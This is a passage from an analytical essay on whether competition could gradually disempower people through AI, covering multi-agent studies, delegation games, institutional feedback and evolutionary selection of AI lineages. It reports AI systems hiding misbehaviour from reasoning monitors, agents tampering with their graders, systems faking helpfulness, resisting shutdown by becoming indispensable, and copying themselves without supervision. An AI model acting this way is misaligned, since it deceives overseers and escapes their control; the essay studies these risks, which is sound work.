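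*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the six kinds of task included web research, financial analysis and software engineering. In the teams, agents worked separately, talked to each other, worked under a central coordinator, or had a coordinator and also talked to each other.

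Teams of agents performed between 80.8 per cent better and 70 per cent worse than a single agent. The best result came in financial analysis, where a coordinator could split the work into parts. In a planning game where each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Teams also tended to do worse where a single agent already got more than 45 per cent of the tasks right. If this pattern holds as models improve, adding agents will help less. The 45 per cent threshold is rough, because the statistical model used to derive it explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

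The failures occur partly because each agent has only part of the history and must condense its information into messages, which lose detail. Agents also use computing power to communicate that a single agent would use on the problem. Mistakes also spread between agents. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times. Teams with a coordinator that checked the work amplified them 4.4 times, so AI teams apparently need something like a manager, for much the same reason human teams do.

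Splitting work among several agents also costs more money. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, it cost 1.7 to 4.0 times as much per task, depending on the group of models.

There is a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion among identical agents. Let Y be the right answer, E the evidence that the agents have, and M the messages that they write on the basis of E. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; E),

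where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing evidence can make it easier to use, but it can't add information about the answer that was not there. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this inequality to argue that one agent should do at least as well as several on the same budget, provided that it makes full use of its evidence. They tested three families of models on questions that require a chain of facts, and single agents matched or beat the teams. The proviso matters, since an agent that loses track of a very long document may well benefit from help.

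*PACE* (2026) pooled nine studies with 516 multi-agent configurations and reached a similar result. It compared teams with a single agent that either answered repeatedly or had the same budget, and the teams did slightly worse in eight of the nine studies. When each agent had different evidence, agents that debated beat agents that only voted by about 7 percentage points, but they still did worse than random guessing among four options. These experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence about the most capable ones.

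None of this rules out Patel's scenario. His copies would gather different experience, so communication could add information, and they would exchange more than text. But the present evidence doesn't support the claim that being copies gives AIs a general advantage in coordination. The experiments also included no human teams, so we can't use them to compare AI teams with human ones. People lose information in meetings too, and an AI team that does worse than a single AI agent may still do better than a department of twenty people.

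### When copies fail together

Copies of an AI should be easy to coordinate because they are alike, but this also means they make similar mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of the faults in a program. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.1 per cent of the faults. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, they still miss 10 per cent, because the second and third reviews find nothing new.

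Less extreme cases are still bad. If the errors of n workers have a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent workers. With a correlation of only 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent judges, and a million are worth no more than that.

Real copies don't behave identically, because their instructions differ and models choose their words partly at random. Taking the most common answer from several attempts by one model often works, which it could not do if every attempt contained the same error. But adding copies doesn't fix mistakes that the model makes every time. In the company with the order to double output, the share of code changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19 per cent to 84 per cent. If one model both writes and reviews a change, it may overlook the same flaw twice.

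Shared errors also change the pattern of losses. If 1,000 employees each independently have a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake on any given day, the firm has to deal with about ten mistakes a day and can plan for them. A thousand copies whose mistakes coincide perfectly would have the same average, but all 1,000 would make a mistake on the same day, on average one day in 100, and none would on the other days. A comparison that covered only a few months without such a day would make the copies look as if they never made serious mistakes.

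A firm that runs several different models gains some protection against failures that copies of a single model would share, but it loses some coordination. The near-perfect communication Patel describes depends on sending internal representations to an exact copy, and different models can't directly use each other's representations. Nobody has measured how much coordination or protection firms would need.

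### Testing a claimed advantage

Suppose the appliance maker announces that AI has cut the cost of writing an advertisement by 90 per cent. Four questions help decide whether this is evidence for the second premise.

An efficiency figure may cover only part of a task. A campaign needs photographs, legal approval and money for airtime as well as writing. If writing was 30 per cent of the campaign's cost, making it 90 per cent cheaper reduces the total cost by 27 per cent.

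A claimed efficiency gain should account for the cost of supervision. A firm that replaces sixteen of its twenty writers with an AI system still pays the other four to check drafts, and someone has to correct whatever they miss. If all twenty earned the same, the firm saves at most 80 per cent of the wages, before paying for the AI system.

The appliance maker's lead over its rivals would probably disappear once they bought the same system, because they would all have cheap advertisements, but that would not give the copywriters their jobs back. AI's advantage over people can be permanent even when the first firm to adopt it gains only a temporary lead, so evidence about a company's profits can make AI's advantage look larger or smaller than it is.

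Finally, the claimed advantage may be only over firms without AI, not over people. Demirer and colleagues compared developers who use AI tools with developers who don't, which shows what people gain from AI but not whether AI does better without them. To find that out, the appliance maker would have to run some campaigns with the four checkers and some without, and compare sales, costs and mistakes for long enough to include rare, serious mistakes.

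## Checking whether roles would pass to AI without anyone deciding it

Even if AI has a large advantage, it doesn't take over jobs unless people make decisions that let it. At the appliance maker, somebody had to buy the system, somebody dropped the checks, and the board eventually let the managers go. The third premise is that competition pushes firms, governments and individuals into *delegation*, or handing tasks and decisions over to AI systems, until people have lost most of their roles without anyone having chosen that outcome.

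### Why firms delegate even when they would rather not

Suppose that two appliance makers each earn $10 million a year and write their own advertisements. If one of them delegates this work to AI, it can advertise more and cut its prices, which takes $4 million of yearly profit from the other. Delegating also costs it $2 million a year, because it now depends on a supplier and has nobody left who can tell why a campaign failed. A firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, depends on both firms' choices:

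| | Rival holds back | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 10 | 6 |
| Firm delegates | 12 | 8 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 2 more by delegating. Both firms therefore delegate and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had delegated. The boards end up with a result they didn't want without either making a mistake. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

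The same thing happens with more firms. Let b be the profit that a firm takes from its rivals if it alone delegates, and c the cost of delegating. Let d be 1 if the firm delegates and 0 if it doesn't, and let D be the share of its rivals that delegate. Its profit is then

10 + b(d − D) − cd.

Delegating adds b − c to a firm's profit, however many rivals have already delegated. Once every firm has delegated, none has an edge and each earns c less than if none had. The firms are in the dilemma whenever b > c > 0.

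Firms can then lose the option of holding back. Suppose each of ten firms needs to earn at least 7 to stay in business. A firm that holds back still earns about 7.3 when six of its nine rivals delegate, but only 6.9 when a seventh does, so it has to delegate or close. Going back may also become impossible. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over. If nobody trains as a copywriter, a firm that regrets delegating its copywriting has nobody to hire. In his AXRP interview, Christiano imagines a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". He thinks people couldn't undo this, partly because they would have no other options.

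If c is greater than b, delegating doesn't pay, so firms don't delegate. If c is negative, firms are better off even after all their rivals have delegated, so there is no dilemma and they would oppose any agreement to hold back. The copywriters still lose their jobs, but they are not players in the game. A negative c may be more common for routine work, and any resistance would then have to come from workers, voters and governments. The value of c is hard to know in advance because some of the cost, such as having nobody who can spot a bad campaign, may take years to appear.

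The one-off game is also too pessimistic, because real firms face the same choice every year. Each firm can hold back from delegating as long as the others do, and delegate permanently once it notices that another firm has started. The firm that delegates first earns 12 a year instead of 10 until the others notice, and 8 instead of 10 from then on. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, and the others need m years to notice, delegating first isn't more profitable than holding back as long as δ^m is at least one half. With δ at 0.9, firms can sustain restraint if they would notice within six years. But this works only if firms can see what their rivals delegate, and if the first to delegate can't drive the others out of business before they react.

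A government can also change the payoffs by taxing delegation. A tax of $3 million a year would cut the 12 in the table to 9 and the 8 to 5, making holding back the better choice in both columns. But a foreign rival that doesn't pay the tax would still delegate, leaving the taxed firm with 6. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. They add that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

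### Why people might be unable to steer the result

The game explains why a firm would hand over a task, but not why people couldn't correct the outcome later. *What failure looks like* suggests that this is because trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. An AI system can try thousands of advertisements for an appliance and keep the ones that sell, but it can't find out in the same way whether customers are glad, ten years later, that they bought it. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we can pursue easily measured goals and how well we can pursue others.

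Managers can respond by improving the measure. If the advertisements mislead people, the firm can count complaints as well as sales, but the system may then find advertisements that mislead people without making them complain. Christiano thinks such repairs will work for a while, but that the system will eventually become too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it, so they will leave the repairs to trial and error as well. He expects some states to slow this process and to fall behind economically and militarily as a result. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals.

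This forecast from 2019 rests on argument, and its most doubtful step is the claim that the repairs would fail. AI could also make it cheaper to measure what people care about, for example by interviewing every customer years after a sale. Whether anybody would pay for those interviews depends on incentives, which leads back to the game.

Critch describes the incentives more generally in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay. He tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, organisation or machine is the cause. He attributes these outcomes to what he calls a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which runs in much the same way no matter which agents carry out which parts of it. He considers wars and economies relatively obvious examples.

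This idea suggests a test for claims about who is to blame. If a process is agent-agnostic, replacing a participant should make little difference. In the delegation game, a board that refuses to delegate loses its customers to one that delegates, so replacing the board changes who owns the surviving firms but not how they operate. Changing the payoffs, as the tax does, can still stop the process altogether, so a process that would continue with different people may not continue under different rules. Critch also accepts that some agent-agnostic processes could benefit humanity.

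A later paper by Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, describes how the process might end. Companies automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually they form a closed "production web" that doesn't need people as workers or customers, and so has no economic reason to protect them. But a fully automated company could belong to such a web and still obey its human shareholders and pay them its profits. Automation alone doesn't explain why it would stop doing so. Whether it would stop depends on which AI systems competition favours and on whether people's property rights hold.

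### How pressure passes between the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument about the economy, culture and the state in six claims:

1. These systems broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
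3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

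The argument depends mainly on the claim that these systems serve people partly because they need them. If voting and shopping were enough to ensure this, automation would leave people's influence largely intact. The evidence is mostly historical. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers extended schooling and political rights, while *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might resemble them. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that well-established institutions can survive a loss of dependence on taxpayers. But even an oil state needs people to staff its police and army, and they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove this last check as well.

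States and individuals also have reasons to delegate to AI. A government may fear falling behind a rival state, or may like AI officials because they never take bribes or build a power base of their own. Individuals may turn to an AI companion because it is always patient. Once enough of social life runs through AI systems, people who avoid them lose contact with others, so individuals, like firms, are at a disadvantage if they hold out.

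The three systems may not keep one another in check, because each remedy that protects people in one system relies more heavily on another, which faces its own pressure to automate. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Suppose that the appliance maker and its rivals dismiss their copywriters, and the government taxes the companies' profits to pay the copywriters an income. The copywriters have money to live on, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on taxes from their wages. If they gain stronger democratic rights to protect the payments, the government becomes more responsive to public opinion, which the companies can influence through advertising and the media.

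They also point to cases in which groups have used power in one system to gain influence in another, such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape government policy and public attitudes. But public health campaigns and regulation eventually cut smoking sharply in many countries, so the example shows that companies can delay a correction for decades, not that they can prevent it. The argument may still hold if people lose the means to make the correction during the delay.

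Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tried to estimate how long this would take. In his simulation, governments neglect long-term problems for visible crises, delegate more to AI and lose the expertise they would need to take decisions back. Without countermeasures, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. With the standard remedies he considers, such as a right to contest decisions, this takes 25 to 35 years. These figures are very weak evidence about the real world, because he assumed that each loss of capacity causes the next. Sahoo doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and he proposes protected budgets and deliberately slow decisions to prevent it.

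### How much people have delegated so far

The company that ordered its developers to double their output delegated checks as well as coding, since it let more changes through without human review. People also hand over decisions in their private lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless it has one of these effects, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered.

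A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. In a typical case of delegated action, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message.

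The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The study also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret. It found signs involving users' actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million, and signs involving their beliefs in 0.048 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may not return to say so.

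Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow users from one conversation to another, so their rate per conversation doesn't give a rate per person. If everybody had 300 conversations a year and the severe belief cases fell on users at random, about 20 per cent of users would have at least one each year. If the cases all came from a few people whose every conversation was a severe case, the figure would be 0.076 per cent. The data also cover only one company's assistant, and the ratings are imperfect, although more than 95 per cent of them fell within one level of a human rating.

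To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. The cause might be new models, more trusting users or a change in who gives feedback. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may rate ordinary answers, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample.

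The ratings may matter more for the third premise. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They rated conversations much lower than average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, but higher than average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People push back against delegation they come to regret, which creates some corrective pressure, but not when they don't notice the harm. The study shows that some people hand over personal decisions because they like the result, without any competitor forcing them to, but it doesn't show that people are losing roles in the economy or the state.

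### Whether people would resist

Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios lack restraining feedback because they assume technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He thinks people's response to AI will depend less on its measurable effects than on how they interpret them, and that interpretations can mobilise people long before the effects arrive. If enough people expect AI to take over, governments and movements may act early enough to stop it. He calls such a break in society's behaviour a "social singularity", and notes that a prediction of overwhelming AI could therefore be self-defeating.

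Jedlička's historical evidence is mixed. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. These episodes show that people resist when machines threaten their livelihoods, but he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived, and mechanisation went ahead. He thinks today's workers may do better, since many of those at risk are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to form a bloc that defends it. That would be another reinforcing loop, so not all of his mechanisms would lead to restraint.

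Kulveit and colleagues do discuss corrective measures, but they expect them to shift the burden or to fall to competition. The disagreement is therefore largely about the strength and timing of resistance, which a small change to the share equation can illustrate. Let x be the share of roles that AI holds, and suppose that it would normally gain ground at s = 0.10 a year. Resistance needs people who have lost something, and there are more of them as x rises. It also needs people who still have leverage, and there are fewer of them as x rises. A simple way to combine the two is to make resistance proportional to x(1 − x), so that

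dx/dt = [0.10 − kx(1 − x)] x(1 − x),

where k measures how strongly people resist.

If k is 0.3, resistance slows AI's growth but never stops it. Even when resistance is strongest, with AI holding half of all roles, it cancels only three quarters of the pressure to delegate. If k is 0.5, AI's share stops growing at about 28 per cent. But if that share has passed about 72 per cent when people start to resist, even this stronger resistance fails, because too few people have any leverage left. The numbers are illustrative, and real resistance is unlikely to follow such a neat formula. Still, Jedlička and Kulveit and colleagues could both be right about how people behave and disagree only about how strong resistance is (k) or how early it starts.

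Jedlička objects to the assumption that AI will spread uniformly, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. He thinks the European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, may absorb job losses with less conflict. A region that restricts delegation could become a refuge for human roles if it can limit competition from outside. Otherwise, it faces the same problem as the taxed firm with a foreign rival.

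Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the order it was aimed at. A few quiet years would therefore be poor evidence against his objection. The objection makes the gradual scenario less certain, but without an estimate of how strong resistance will be, it can't show that the scenario is unlikely.

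### Restraint under competition in 2026

Several events in 2026 tested the AI industry's restraint. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This follows the logic of the delegation game, because a promise to hold back alone is hard to keep when rivals are close behind. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it had to pause.

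On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. This looks like the start of a repeated game. Restraint requires companies to be able to see whether rivals are cheating, and evaluators make that easier, but the harder step of slowing down still depends on others doing the same.

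The White House accord of 29 September goes a little further in the same direction. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit (2026) in *'Robust Internal Control'*, so it may make the companies' behaviour more visible, but a company that departs from it faces no added legal penalty. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Any limit that binds both of these main competitors would require talks between them, but the two countries had not agreed on a limit.

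All these measures concern how companies build and release AI. None of them requires an appliance maker to keep its copywriters.

The 2023 Writers Guild of America strike, which Jedlička mentions, is closer to the third premise. Film and television writers demanded limits on AI, and the agreement that ended the strike restricted how the studios could use it. The agreement covered all the major studios, so accepting it put none of them at a disadvantage to the others. The writers could win these terms because the studios still needed their work. A strike by people whose work AI can already do would cost their employers much less.

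## Checking which AI systems competition would favour

If people hand most of their roles to AI systems, their future will depend partly on what those systems are like. The fourth premise is that competition will not reliably favour systems that look after people. This would be true if systems that ignore people's welfare spread at least as fast as systems that protect it, even if none of them hated people or wanted power.

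### How selection could produce selfish systems

Hendrycks bases his argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (*variation*), later versions must resemble earlier ones (*retention*), and some variants must spread faster than others (*differential fitness*). None of these conditions requires genes, and AI systems plausibly meet all three. Firms adapt the systems to different tasks, build new versions from old ones, and copy the successful ones more often.

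Hendrycks also appeals to the *Price equation*, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w Δz)/W.

Here z is an individual's amount of the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and Z and W are the population averages of z and w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. Δz is the average difference in the trait between an individual's successors and the individual, and E is an average over the population. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes that happen while one generation produces the next.

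Suppose half of the AI systems that write advertisements never mislead customers (z = 1) and the other half do so whenever that is profitable (z = 0). Each honest system leaves one successor, and each misleading one leaves three. The average W is then 2, the covariance is −0.5, and the first term is −0.25, so the honest share falls from 50 to 25 per cent. Now suppose developers retrain a third of the misleading systems' successors to be honest. The second term becomes +0.25, so the honest share stays at 50 per cent.

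The equation is true by definition for any trait, so we can't use it to work out whether honest or misleading systems leave more successors. Hendrycks needs separate reasons to think that selfish systems leave more.

Hendrycks's main reason is that constraints remove options. The appliance maker might tell its system never to mislead customers, while a rival tells its own system only not to get caught. The rival's system can do everything the honest one can, and it can also mislead customers when that is profitable and unlikely to be discovered. Hendrycks also compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one that a firm's daily operations depend on. Managers are more likely to switch off the first, so over time more of the systems still in use are hard to remove.

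Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats them both. Flukes that affected ants in this way left more offspring, so the behaviour spread without any fluke planning it. The definition also covers an AI system that only takes over a copywriter's job, so showing that competition favours "selfish" AI doesn't show that it favours AI that deceives people or seeks power.

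Evolution has also produced much cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it could do the same between AI and people. Animals help partners who can return the favour, but he thinks people will have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems resemble one another more than they resemble us. A cooperative group can beat a less cooperative one, but a group of AI systems would gain by including people only if people contributed something. Very intelligent systems might work out what is morally right. That would protect people only if moral truths exist, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them.

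### People as breeders

In 2025, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that people select AI systems much as breeders select animals, and that selection can be ruthless without producing ruthless creatures. In his talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry gives the example of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. Breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and the Price equation holds for dogs as it does for wolves, but breeders decide which dogs have many offspring. A gene can be "selfish", in the sense that it spreads, while making the dogs that carry it friendly.

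Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, individuals inherit their features from a few parents, and small variations accumulate without anyone planning them. In AI development, by contrast, companies copy ideas from competitors, and engineers redesign whole systems because they can partly foresee the effects. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more control intelligent agents have over the process, the less reason there is to expect the traits that blind selection produces.

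Boudry accepts that blind selection would be dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls it a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. He finds this argument better founded than the more common one from *instrumental convergence*, which holds that an AI with almost any goal will try to preserve itself because it can't achieve the goal once someone switches it off. So he and Hendrycks disagree mainly about who or what does the selecting.

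Hendrycks anticipated the objection, arguing that people who choose AI systems are rarely free to pick the safest because they have to keep up with competitors. He counts it as natural selection when a manager chooses a system because the firm would otherwise lose customers, and on this view nearly all industrial AI development already counts. Boudry and Friederich respond that even fierce market competition isn't blind selection, and compare AI with nuclear power and aviation, two other risky technologies.

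Calling the process breeding rather than natural selection doesn't settle the fourth premise. Breeders select for what they themselves want, and a guard dog can obey its owner and still be dangerous to everyone else. The appliance maker wants a system that sells appliances and obeys its managers. That system may have no drive for dominance and still do nothing for the copywriters or for customers who buy things they don't need. Boudry and Friederich's objection is therefore strong against Hendrycks's picture of power-hungry machines, but weaker against the claim that competition won't reliably favour systems that look after people in general.

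Breeders also have to recognise the trait they want. Lo and Zhao work through an example in which people penalise an AI system by removing some of its copies if they judge it to be self-serving. Being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. People never detect the fakers, and they misjudge one in ten of the other systems. Helpful systems then spread fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. Openly self-serving systems do better if the penalty is smaller. If it is larger, fakers do better, because people sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake but never penalise fakers.

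Some evidence suggests that faking is a real problem. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop. They also cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. These cases show that evaluation can fail, but not how often customers or developers favour a system because it fooled them.

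### When breeding gives way to natural selection

Breeding ends when people no longer decide which systems get copied and how they change. Boudry and Friederich warn that AI systems could "go feral", reproducing without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems competing in this way could be a grave danger. The appliance maker would take a small step in that direction if it let its advertising system choose its own replacement, and a larger one if it let the system rent computers and run extra copies of itself without asking.

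*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. According to Stuff South Africa's account of the paper, a language model might work out which functions it needs to copy itself and then find code that provides them. AI systems could also pass on what they learn and improve by design instead of waiting for random mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. This complicates Boudry and Friederich's argument, because intelligent direction makes evolution safer while people do the directing but could make it much faster once AI systems do.

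Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be central, absolute and complete. Boudry replied that they overstate how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime, though he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* by appealing to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. This principle gives a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that the danger is close.

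### Butler's conjecture

The English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world. But he thought it reasonable to expect that "the machines will treat us kindly", because their existence would depend on ours. Hendrycks expects this mutual dependence to end once AI systems are capable enough. A November 2026 draft paper by Lo and Zhao examines the consequences of mutual dependence while it lasts.

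Lo and Zhao imagine competing *lineages* of AI. A lineage consists of systems that inherit the same tendency to behave in a certain way, such as the members of one company's model family. Each system either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to multiply. They call these behaviours "aligned" and "self-directed". Here "aligned" behaviour is called *helpful*, because that word describes what a system does rather than what it wants.

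For helpful behaviour to spread, people have to favour the AI lineages that help them. It isn't enough for AI to depend on people in general. Suppose two lineages both rely on human engineers, and one spends a tenth of its income on the engineers' health care. The engineers stay healthy and repair both lineages equally well. The lineage that paid nothing gets the same repairs and has more money for new copies, so it grows faster.

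In the model, a single fault, power shortage or shutdown can stop all the systems in a lineage at once, and people then restore some of them. If people tend to restore the helpful ones, helpful behaviour puts a system at a disadvantage in normal times but makes it more likely to be restored after a failure.

Let p be the chance of a shared failure in one AI generation and c the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by being helpful. People restore a helpful system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. Let h be people's capacity to restore systems and a the systems' capacity to repair themselves. If people offer no rewards in normal times and s is more than one half, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when its share of helpful behaviour is

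f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1).

The best share is zero if the result is negative and 100 per cent if it is above one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the effect of restoring self-directed systems by mistake, and the third the effect of self-repair.

If failures occur in 2 per cent of AI generations and helpful behaviour uses 10 per cent of a system's resources, the best share can't exceed 20 per cent, even with perfect targeting and no self-repair. It is zero unless people's targeting is more than about 86 per cent accurate. It is also zero, however accurate the targeting, once the systems' capacity to repair themselves reaches about a fifth of people's capacity to restore them.

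People can do much better by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times. If the reward is a fraction B of a system's normal resources, competition favours entirely helpful lineages whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. With 90 per cent accuracy and c at 10 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. This is the most hopeful result in the paper, because markets already reward useful products. But people would have to reward systems for benefiting people in general, and customers normally pay for benefits to themselves.

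### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a shock hits one period in ten. In normal periods, a lineage's self-directed systems double in number, while its helpful ones multiply by only 1.5 because they spend a quarter of their resources on people. In a shock, only a tenth of the self-directed systems survive, by repairing themselves. People restore all the helpful systems that can't repair themselves, so the number of helpful systems stays the same.

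If a lineage multiplies by N in a normal period and by S in a shock, its long-run growth rate per period is 0.9 ln N + 0.1 ln S, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of helpful behaviour | Normal period | Shock | Nine normal periods and one shock | Long-run growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | × 0.1 | × 51 | 0.394 |
| 30 per cent | × 1.85 | × 0.37 | × 94 | 0.454 |
| All | × 1.5 | × 1 | × 38 | 0.365 |

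The lineage with 30 per cent helpful behaviour grows fastest, although complete self-direction gives the highest average number of successors. A self-directed system leaves 1.81 successors in an average period, and a helpful one leaves 1.45. These averages do not show how long a lineage takes to recover from heavy losses, which is more than three normal periods if it loses 90 per cent of its systems.

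AI systems that repair themselves well enough don't need helpful behaviour as insurance against shocks. Suppose self-repair saves 60 per cent of systems in a shock rather than 10 per cent. It adds the same amount for both kinds of system, so a shock now multiplies the number of self-directed systems by 0.6 and the number of helpful ones by 1.5. The best share of helpful behaviour is then zero, as it would be at 40 per cent. People still restore helpful systems as before, but the extra protection no longer outweighs the disadvantage of being helpful.

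The result also depends on the systems in a lineage behaving independently. If all the copies acted alike in each period, the lineage could not contain a mixture of behaviours, and only the rows for "none" and "all" would matter. With these numbers, complete self-direction does better, at 0.394 against 0.365. Lo and Zhao confirm that, in general, coordination within a lineage makes helpful behaviour harder to sustain. The close coordination that Patel expects between copies could therefore make AI both more efficient and less likely to benefit people.

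### How the incentive to help could disappear

In the illustration, self-repair simply improves. Lo and Zhao also let lineages divide resources between people and self-repair. While people provide more protection for the same resources, the most successful lineages are those that help people. As soon as self-repair provides more, the best share of helpful behaviour drops straight to zero, so watching for a slow decline might give no warning.

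Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect even if technology stands still. In the illustration, people's help adds 0.9 to the factor by which helpful systems multiply in a shock. If the AI population grows fourfold and the same repair crews serve all of it, their help adds only 0.225, and the best share falls from 30 per cent to zero. This applies to repairs that take someone's time, such as replacing damaged machines. A software fix can serve a million copies as easily as one, so people's capacity to restore AI systems doesn't always shrink as AI spreads.

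People may also stop distinguishing between helpful and self-directed systems. Careful evaluation costs money, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour it encourages. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who evaluate carefully have fewer descendants than those who don't, and over the generations careful evaluation disappears. It can survive if there are enough evaluators at the start and they keep enough of the benefit. The incentive is realistic, since a firm that pays for thorough checks faces the same problem as one that holds back from delegating while its rivals go ahead. Inherited habits are a strange way to represent this, though, because companies and governments can change their policies in a week.

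### How much help people need to survive

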